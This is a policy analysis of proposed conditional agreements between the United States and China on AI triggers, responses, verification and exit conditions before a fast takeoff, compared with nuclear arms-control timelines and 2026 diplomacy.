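# Agreements between states on AI triggers and responses made before a fast takeoff

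## What a conditional agreement contains and why time is short

In a conditional agreement on artificial intelligence, states promise to take a stated action (the response) if a stated event (the trigger) occurs in the development of AI. Each such promise is a conditional commitment. Proposals for these agreements concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and above all the two countries that lead in building it, the United States and China. States have settled rules ahead of dangerous encounters in other fields, as the American and Soviet navies did for their ships in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The AI proposals stem from a worry that the dangerous period of AI progress could begin and end in less time than governments usually need to reach an agreement.

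### Takeoff and decision time

Takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI progress, so that capabilities rise much faster than before. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, starts from growth without this feedback. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together these multiply to 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". If AI systems do part of the research, progress produces more and faster AI researchers, who produce further progress, and the growth rate itself rises. In theory, such growth can reach infinity on a finite date. In practice, frictions usually slow it into an S-curve well before then. According to the report, nobody knows where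 those frictions will set in, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends held until it matched the human total, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the stock of chips to run it on grows 2.5 times. Total research effort would then grow at roughly the AI rate, and Forethought expects a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. The paper notes that this extrapolation could fail for several reasons, including limits on power, chip production and training data.

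The important quantity for governments is decision time, the time between when leaders learn of a danger and when it is too late to act. Takeoff shortens it by making the danger develop faster, and secrecy or poor measurement shortens it by delaying when leaders find out. Forethought illustrates this by imagining the history of 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle his answer to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The two leaders had thirteen days to find a way out in 1962, so their success without an agreed plan does not show that leaders could do the same in a much faster crisis.

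*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether speed is the main danger. Sarah Kreps holds that the worst risk comes from a long period in which neither rival can tell how far along the other is, so a faster and more open race might even steady relations. Miles Brundage answers that the pace is itself the problem because it rewards cutting corners on safety. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a state that wrongly fears a rival's imminent breakthrough may still attack to prevent it. An agreed trigger could ease Kreps's worry without anyone having to go faster, provided that both sides can see whether it has been met.

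### How long agreements take

The alternative to agreeing beforehand is crisis-time negotiation, or bargaining over terms after the dangerous event has begun. Two nuclear agreements suggest how long it takes to negotiate detailed terms.

New START cut the strategic nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia. According to the US Department of Defense, Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced their goals on 1 April 2009, formal talks opened in Rome on 24 April, the presidents signed the treaty on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. This was a fairly easy case, because the two governments had an earlier treaty to build on and the presidents worked on two of the central limits themselves. Even so, in July 2009 they could agree only on ranges for those limits, such as 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles, and the earlier treaty expired that December, four months before they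 signed its successor.

The Iran nuclear deal took longer. Iran and six powers reached an interim deal on 24 November 2013, opened talks on the full agreement on 17 February 2014, extended those talks twice, and announced the result on 14 July 2015 (Arms Control Association, *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*). The agreement ran to 159 pages with five annexes (Arms Control Association, *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*). After a 60-day review in the US Congress and votes in the Iranian parliament, it took effect on 16 January 2016. Forethought has these steps in mind when it warns that institutions keep rigid schedules while technology accelerates.

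Comparing such spans with AI progress requires a measure of its pace. METR, which tests AI systems, uses the "time horizon", the length of the tasks a system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) reports that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time fall between these two figures. The UK AI Security Institute's "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success, and Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

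If the measured task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. At four months per doubling, it grows 8-fold in a year (three doublings) and 32-fold in twenty months (five doublings). The table applies this calculation to the actual dates.

| Span | Dates | Length | Growth at one doubling per four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, formal talks to signature | 24 April 2009 to 8 April 2010 | 11½ months | about 7-fold |
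| New START, formal talks to entry into force | 24 April 2009 to 5 February 2011 | 21½ months | about 40-fold |
| Iran, talks on the full deal to its announcement | 17 February 2014 to 14 July 2015 | 17 months | about 19-fold |
| Iran, interim deal to full deal | 24 November 2013 to 14 July 2015 | just under 20 months | about 30-fold |
| Iran, talks on the full deal to implementation | 17 February 2014 to 16 January 2016 | 23 months | about 54-fold |

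The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over twenty months, task length would grow more than 100-fold at METR's 89-day doubling time, but only about 7-fold at its older seven-month figure. These figures measure only task length. A system that handles tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and a dangerous ability could arrive early or late on the curve.

All of this assumes a steady growth rate, which a takeoff would end. If, for illustration, the first doubling took four months and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, five doublings would take a little over twelve months. That is 32-fold growth in about the time it took to negotiate and sign New START.

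How long a treaty takes to negotiate depends on politics as much as on the work involved, and frightened governments can move faster. The Iran talks also had the advantage of an interim deal, under which Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20%, began diluting its existing stock, and admitted inspectors more often. As a result, the danger mostly stopped growing during the talks. Rival AI powers would need a similar freeze before they could safely negotiate for twenty months, and they would have to agree on that freeze first.

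### The five parts

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that once AI systems do more than half of either side's frontier AI research, both will cap training, the computing-heavy stage that produces a new model. The cap will start within 7 days and last 90 days, with checks at declared data centres, meaning those their owners have listed for the other side. A complete agreement of this kind has five parts: a trigger, someone who declares it met, a response, verification and an exit condition. A and B have not agreed on who declares the trigger met.

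Their trigger is a share of research work, which is hard to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes the best-known alternative, a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" whose threshold is easier to measure because it is set in compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model. Crossing the threshold leads only to compulsory audits, because compute is a rough first filter for models that may be risky. A finding of unacceptable risk triggers a pause.

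A and B have not said who declares that the trigger has been met. If each state reports only on itself, B has to trust A's count of its own research. If either can declare for both, a state that has fallen behind can halt the leader with an accusation, though it must then halt too. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, make the declaration. The Iran deal gave a similar role to an outside body, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sanctions were to end once Iran had taken certain steps. The agency reported on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken them, and the lifting of sanctions began that day.

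A and B's agreed response is a cap on training, which is less than a halt. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would still improve under a limit on training compute, through better data and algorithms. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a narrower response, in which the state pauses only the model that its testers judge too risky and others carry on. A and B's cap binds both states whichever of them crosses the line, which is fairer in one sense but a heavier burden on the state that has not crossed it.

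Verification is how each side checks that the other has kept its promises. *International Agreements on AI Safety* ranks four families of methods from least to most feasible: devices built into the chips, inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial intelligence. All four would be harder to use in the agreement between A and B, because A's cap lasts only 90 days. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required a full update of the shared database every six months. On that schedule, A's whole cap could fall between two updates. A and B would need pre-positioned verification, with inspectors, equipment and data exchanges in place before the trigger. Even these measures would not cover a data centre that the other side had left off its list.

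The exit condition states when the restrictions end, and past treaties offer little guidance on writing one. Finke examined arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with particular criteria that would void it entirely. Most instead cover a state that wants to leave before the goal is met. He separates relaxation conditions, which loosen a limit, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. He argues that a good condition should track the real level of risk, be unambiguous, leave states enough sovereignty, and have precedent. The first two can conflict, as with A and B's cap, which unambiguously ends after 90 days whether or not the danger has passed. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can also spend the 90 days preparing larger training runs for day 91.

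Finke himself recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so signatories could stay ahead of an outsider who started building one. At the rate used above, task length would also double in four months.

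### Substance, procedure and capacity

States do not need to settle all five parts in advance. They can agree on the substance of the response, as A and B have done with a cap that takes effect in 7 days and lasts for 90. When the trigger comes, they then only need to determine whether it has been met and whether both sides comply.

States can instead agree in advance only on the procedure for reaching a decision. A and B might agree that if the same trigger occurs, their delegations will meet within 48 hours in a named place, with named experts and the authority to sign. The cap would be left undecided until then. This suits governments that expect to know much more by that time, and Finke thinks states' assessments of AI will change faster than their views in most other fields. It also leaves the hardest bargaining for the crisis, though the preliminaries would already be settled.

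Alternatively, the two states can build only the capacity to act: a standing line for warnings, people on each side who know their counterparts, and inspectors with training and equipment. Neither state then has to accept a cap or even meet with the other.

New START had all three. Its substance included a ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads for each side. Its procedures included a commission that either party could convene over a question of compliance, and its capacity included a pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that passed notifications between the two governments. Finke's scheme also combines substance and procedure, since it fixes the restriction at the start and leaves the terms for loosening it to a procedure.

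So far, the AI agreements between the United States and China mostly create capacity, such as channels for sharing information. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November 2026 that the two governments would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. In the account in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he named no step that either government must take after an alert. If A and B had only such a channel, B could learn of the crossing on the day it happened, but the two would only then start bargaining over a cap.

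## The case for fixing triggers and responses in advance

If B had only a warning channel, it would face something like the "rival AI deployment problem". In this thought experiment, a state has convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75% likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears that the deployment will threaten its security or its values. The state can let the rival go ahead, seek an agreement on how the rival will use the system, or try to coerce the rival into stopping.

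Acquiescence avoids a war but lets the rival alone decide how carefully to test the system and what to use it for. Great powers have occasionally accepted losses of this kind. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union itself dissolved in 1991 without a major war. Coercion can start with sanctions and go on to sabotage and air strikes. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges but only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Coercion can also escalate. According to an essay on Lawfare, a website on national security law, a side falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack the leader before the race ends.

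An agreement would need to ban deployment until the developer can show that the system does what its makers intend, and to limit what the system is used for. Governments could easily accept its use for medical research, but basic physics would be harder to accept because it might lead to new weapons.

Agreement is the least bad choice for a state, but only if the state knows how advanced its rival's AI is and has two years to act. The Iran nuclear deal took 23 months to negotiate, so talks at that pace would finish only a month before a two-year warning ran out. With six months' warning, the state would probably have to choose between acquiescing and coercing its rival. Supporters of advance terms therefore want governments to negotiate before any warning comes.

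### Promises that begin with "if"

Before a fast takeoff, governments would be bargaining over a danger that many officials doubt will ever arrive. A conditional promise makes this easier. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for AI in 2023, calls such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are.

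Karnofsky's main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting that help. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Since most tests are easier than the real task, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when a model seems close to having this capability.

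Someone who expects AI to reach a given capability next year and someone who expects it never will can both promise to adopt safeguards if it does. The first expects to need the safeguards soon, and the second expects to pay for little more than testing. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of this idea for their own models. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a 2025 op-ed in the South China Morning Post, extends it to states. The US and China would not have to agree on whether human-level AI is two years away or ten to sign a treaty that limits development only when serious threats come close.

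This explains why states that disagree might sign, but it gives less reason to expect them to act. A sceptical government signs readily because it expects never to have to carry out the response, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will do if the condition is met. Agreements between states also demand more of sceptics than Karnofsky's example suggests, because verification set up in advance requires even a government that thinks the danger imaginary to open its data centres to its rival.

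A company can also meet its commitment by building the safeguards itself and then carrying on. The promises Karnofsky describes therefore already include a condition for ending a pause, but states that promise to pause have to write one into their agreement.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional treaty between states in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which builds on a 2024 essay in *Time*. The treaty would cover private and public developers, including military ones, and would need both the United States and China as members. Unlike some other proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

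AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it as research advances. The paper does not choose a number, and the earlier proposals it reviews set thresholds for regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Once a model passed the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test it at intervals during its development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management.

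The institutes then judge the results. They must be "convinced" that the model poses no unacceptable risk from loss of human control, other malfunctions, or misuse. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, each government must enforce the pause of that model in its own territory.

The treaty has no separate rule for ending the pause. It presumably lasts until the institutes change their minds, so the standard of proof matters a great deal. In the Time essay's example, developers would have to show that the risk of losing control was below 0.002% a year, which the essay described as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. The later paper leaves the level open and cites a US regulator's goal for reactors, a chance of core damage below 0.01% a year. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's parts fail, but nobody has a comparable method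 for AI, and the UK institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The paper also reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. A capable model could therefore stay paused indefinitely even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

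The institutes are also national bodies, and security rules may let each one run the most sensitive tests only on models built in its own country. The members would then have to accept one another's verdicts. The United States, for example, would have to trust a Chinese body's opinion of a Chinese model. When the paper came out in March 2025, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

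The treaty also covers only AI that goes wrong or falls into the wrong hands. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, a summary from the Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit where Scholefield and Barten work, puts the geopolitical risks of superintelligence that obeys its makers outside the treaty's scope. B may fear those risks in particular. A's model could pass every audit, and the treaty would then let A build a lead that B could never recover from.

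### The intelligence explosion convention

In *Idea*, a working note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes a procedure that could also address this fear. He would define a threshold for the start of the "intelligence explosion", his term for the period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the world had crossed the threshold, using AI benchmarks, figures on AI investment and macroeconomic indicators as guidelines.

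MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a risk of seizing control and before any country has overwhelming power, so that rivals can still make credible threats, such as withholding essential equipment. He also wants it late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion coming within their normal planning period and AI systems can help with the deliberations. Nobody knows whether a single threshold can meet both conditions. If the danger becomes obvious only after one country has pulled far ahead, none can.

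The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel declares the threshold crossed, and to hold a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. The delegates would give input, but MacAskill expects the United States to keep most of the control, because he thinks a more equal arrangement would be much harder to achieve politically. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter, he says, was almost entirely an American text.

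The convention would draft several treaties. Some would concern AI itself: limits on further development, spending on safety, who may have superintelligence, and what rights digital beings should have. Others would cover new weapons of mass destruction, the resources of the oceans and of space, how to preserve democracy once armies and police no longer need people, and how people can keep economic power when machines do the work. MacAskill also leaves room for problems nobody has thought of yet.

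Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, governments agree on the response before the trigger, leaving only the institutes' verdict undecided. Under MacAskill's convention, they agree in advance mainly that development will stop and who may join the talks. Most of the bargaining happens after the trigger, although the danger should grow more slowly while they negotiate.

A month is very short for this work, given that New START, which covered a single subject, took eleven and a half months to negotiate and sign. MacAskill replies that AI could speed up the deliberations, that the delegates could extend the convention, and that scheduling a convention would draw experts into preparing for it, much as the drafters of constitutions often do most of their work before a convention meets. The more this preparation succeeds, the more the convention resembles a treaty that states have agreed beforehand.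 He calls writing substantive rules now the most compelling major alternative to his plan.

The plan is easier for the leader to accept because the pause lasts only a month. At the four-month doubling rate used earlier, the tasks a rival's systems can handle would grow by about a fifth if it kept working through that month, so a leader several months ahead would stay ahead. MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, but concedes that the plan might fail if the gap is only a few months. He also says it works best for a takeoff lasting months or a few years. If takeoff came within days or weeks, which he thinks very unlikely, the delegates would arrive too late unless governments had agreed to begin the pause as soon as the threshold was crossed.

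### What each side expects the other to do

A known threshold could also help leaders act at the same time. AI progress is gradual, so on any given day there is little reason to stop instead of waiting another month. MacAskill argues that a declared threshold gives politicians and campaigners a definite point to organise around.

Two states that both prefer a mutual pause may still race if they doubt each other. Suppose states A and B each value a mutual pause at 4, racing while the other pauses at 3, mutual racing at 2, and pausing while the other races at 0. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 4*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Pausing is therefore better only when *q* is above two thirds. If A thinks B is as likely to pause as not, A races. A rule that both sides have published and rehearsed could raise *q* above two thirds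 without changing either side's preferences.

The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing then pays more than pausing whatever A expects B to do, so the rule fails unless something else enforces it, which is a simple form of the commitment problem. MacAskill replies, in effect, that racing alone is worth less than it looks, because a leader that holds the convention reduces the risk that rivals will steal its models, cut its supply chain or attack first. He adds that politicians now in power may be uneasy about an upheaval that could remove them.

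Even in the friendlier game, A must believe that B has stopped. Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) that each side would have to slow down without being able to rule out that its rival was carrying on. He favours restraints that benefit a state whatever its rival does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force. Even with a published trigger for when B is supposed to stop, A can learn whether B has done so only through verification.

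### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A state that does not know whether it will end up ahead or behind has a reason to accept terms that are fair in either case. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this argument for a deal to share future resources, a larger bargain than a pause. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

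In the model, either the United States or China gains a decisive advantage if there is no deal. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both sides agree that the United States has probability *p* of winning. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so its satisfaction is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The United States' average satisfaction from the race is therefore 4*p*, the same as from a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units. For China, the equivalent is 10^(4(1 − *p*)) units.

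At even odds, each side would prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to racing, and an equal split would give each of them 5,000. The United States prefers the equal split if 4*p* is below the logarithm of 5,000, about 3.7, so it accepts at any odds up to about 92%. China accepts if the American odds are above about 8%. The table applies the formula to a range of odds.

| Odds that the United States wins | Least share it would accept | Least share China would accept | Left over to bargain with |
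|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 80% | 16% | 0.06% | 84% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

On average, waiting reduces the surplus. Suppose the American odds are 80% today, and news next year will move them to either 65% or 95% with equal probability. If the odds fall, the surplus rises from 84% to 96%, but if they rise, it drops to 37%. The average is 66%, so the two sides should expect to lose about a fifth of the surplus by waiting. Waiting lowers the expected surplus at any starting odds, because the surplus falls more and more steeply as the result becomes certain.

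The main objection is that both sides already have some idea of who is ahead. According to Fortune (2026), President Trump declared in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it, and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, argues that US export controls have significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking. According to the South China Morning Post op-ed, Chinese firms are close behind the leading American ones and ahead in some respects. Amir asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Leaders with such views will judge each clause by which side it is likely to burden.

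Supporters can reply that the argument needs only uncertainty about the final result, which an early lead does not remove. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says the Biden administration believed a country could lead the AI race without necessarily winning it, and that a similar view exists in China. In Forethought's model, the United States would still gain a great deal from an equal split if it put its chances of winning at 80%.

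This reply depends on how much the two sides fear losing. If they are less averse to risk, so that satisfaction grows with the square root of resources, the equal split suits both only when the odds are between about 30% and 70%. If they do not mind risk at all, their minimum demands add up to slightly more than the total, so no deal is possible. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal, because if each side privately gives itself a 95% chance of winning, each demands at least 63% of the resources, more than they can both have. However, the model leaves out the possibility that the race ends badly for both sides, which would make a deal more attractive.

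The objection is stronger against a trigger agreement than against a deal that divides resources. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty pauses whichever model fails its audit. That sounds neutral when either country might build such a model first, but if everyone expects it to be American, Washington would see the treaty as a promise to stop American companies. Forethought expects the leader to hold out for better terms and suggests that the side behind could offer it a larger share to settle early. MacAskill's convention already concedes a lot to the leader, since the United States pauses for only a month and keeps most of the control over the resulting treaties. China would have to decide whether the chance to advise on them was worth stopping its own development.

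## The case for building channels and capacity without fixing terms

Other proposals would not yet put that choice to China or ask the United States to promise anything. Their supporters want governments to build the means of slowing AI development, and to get some practice discussing it with each other, before anyone decides whether to slow it.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter. They asked the US government to help build, with other countries, the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were concerned about AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. They asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, so someone who would oppose a slowdown today could still sign.

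The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, identified three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to pace it is a good way to handle the risk. The letter did not argue for any of them in detail. IFP judged that the first has some empirical support. In one METR forecast, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to 2028. There is less evidence that partial automation has already made AI improve faster. Anthropic's own tests suggest that improvement sped up with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, had seen no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The other two claims rest mostly on qualitative arguments.

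IFP still favours preparing. It expects the public to demand immediate action if the risks do appear, and governments without a plan may then resort to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the letter in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. The news agency ANI listed his three steps in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026) as outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the industry should regulate itself at all, especially on the advice of a company that was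 winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Eleven weeks later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that his proposals include letting the government block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, he also wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies keep a lead that lets them take more care.

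Amodei's plan therefore gets its extra time from the American lead, which IFP estimates at about eight months. If each wait delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese developers did not slow down, three or four waits would use up the lead. This is a worst case, because American companies could do other work during a wait and Chinese firms learn partly from American models. But a country that keeps slowing down alone will eventually need a longer lead or a rival that slows down too.

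### Drafting terms without signing them

Under IFP's conditional version of "pacing," experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. The thresholds could be based on how fast models improve, or on something more concrete, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.

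The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would draft the thresholds and the plans for moving resources, with advice from companies, including foreign ones. IFP does not ask the government or the companies to commit to carrying out the plans. If a threshold were crossed, officials would only consider moving the resources. IFP sees most of the value in planning for the "day after" a sudden jump in capabilities.

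One of IFP's tests for its 23 recommendations is that each must cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research. This makes the plan easier for a sceptic to accept than Karnofsky's if-then commitments, because governments make no promise they might regret. For the same reason, a rival that sees a government support the plan learns almost nothing about what that government would do in an emergency.

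The preparations also include verification. IFP argues that without better verification technology, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would have to rely on mass inspections or close whole data centres, and pacing would in practice mean pausing. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that would build test facilities and a pilot data centre whose use outsiders could check. It also proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how they will use their computers, then compete for prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that someone else cheated. American intelligence agencies would look for data centres that a rival had not declared.

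IFP proposes that the US and China use their dialogue to work on common guidelines for managing automated research, and to discuss which verification tools they might use and whether a third party should do the auditing. It notes that companies from both countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

The same report recommends tighter export controls, which IFP thinks could help extend the American lead to more than two years in the best case. IFP expects a longer lead to give Washington more time and a stronger position in any talks. However, in Forethought's model of the race, the two sides have less to bargain over as the leader's odds of winning rise. A longer lead could therefore let Washington demand better terms but make it less likely that any terms suit both sides.

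### A standing channel

Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, propose a smaller step in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They describe a permanent body in which the two countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Its structure borrows from the 1998 agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such arrangements can last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both governments gain something from attending.

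Existing lines of communication between the United States and China have a poor record. Nobody answered when Washington called the Beijing hotline after US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or when it called after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The people on these lines may also lack the expertise to judge a technical failure.

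To avoid this, Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the new channel and to exchange ordinary messages often enough to keep it working. The State Department could lead for the United States, with technical help from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, so that a warning reaches technical staff without first going up the political chain. The channel would carry only facts, and neither side would have to send them. China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has for earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection against that is for both governments to fear the same incidents.

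For a fast takeoff, the main weakness of this design is its definition of an incident. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, is misused or behaves unexpectedly, endangering life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. Suppose state A reaches the trigger in the earlier example of states A and B, with its AI systems doing more than half of its frontier research. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody is in immediate danger, so A has no incident to report.

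*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggests something closer to what B would need, modeled on the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. An AI version could require each country to notify the other of major training runs. B would then hear about a new system before it was finished, but A would have to reveal a good deal about its progress.

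### Talks that are not negotiations

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) of the Brookings Institution propose that technical experts from the US and Chinese governments meet regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks aim for modest limits on both countries' AI. They also think it too early for the "red lines" that the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define. They suggest that limits might come later, after the two sides have built some trust.

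Their guiding idea is "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure wise, without making it conditional on what the other does. Their example is the 2024 declaration by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither gave anything up in exchange.

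Parallel action suits measures that help a country whatever its rival does. Testing a model before release, for example, protects the country that tests even if its rival does not. But in the earlier game between A and B, neither state pauses unless it expects the other to pause too. A mutual pause therefore depends on promises of the form "I will if you will", which parallel action rules out.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the agenda short for practical reasons. When the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mostly technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade and politics. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, because each could turn a discussion of safety into an argument about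 which country gets ahead.

### What the two governments did in 2026

The dialogue began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that the countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the first written terms. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the two governments' nearly identical statements, which create a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China kept "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which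 incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

The gap remained when the leaders met again. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the next exchange to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither topic.

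Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the leaders did not include this in any written statement after the talks. The governments must still decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

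Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

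| Understanding | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
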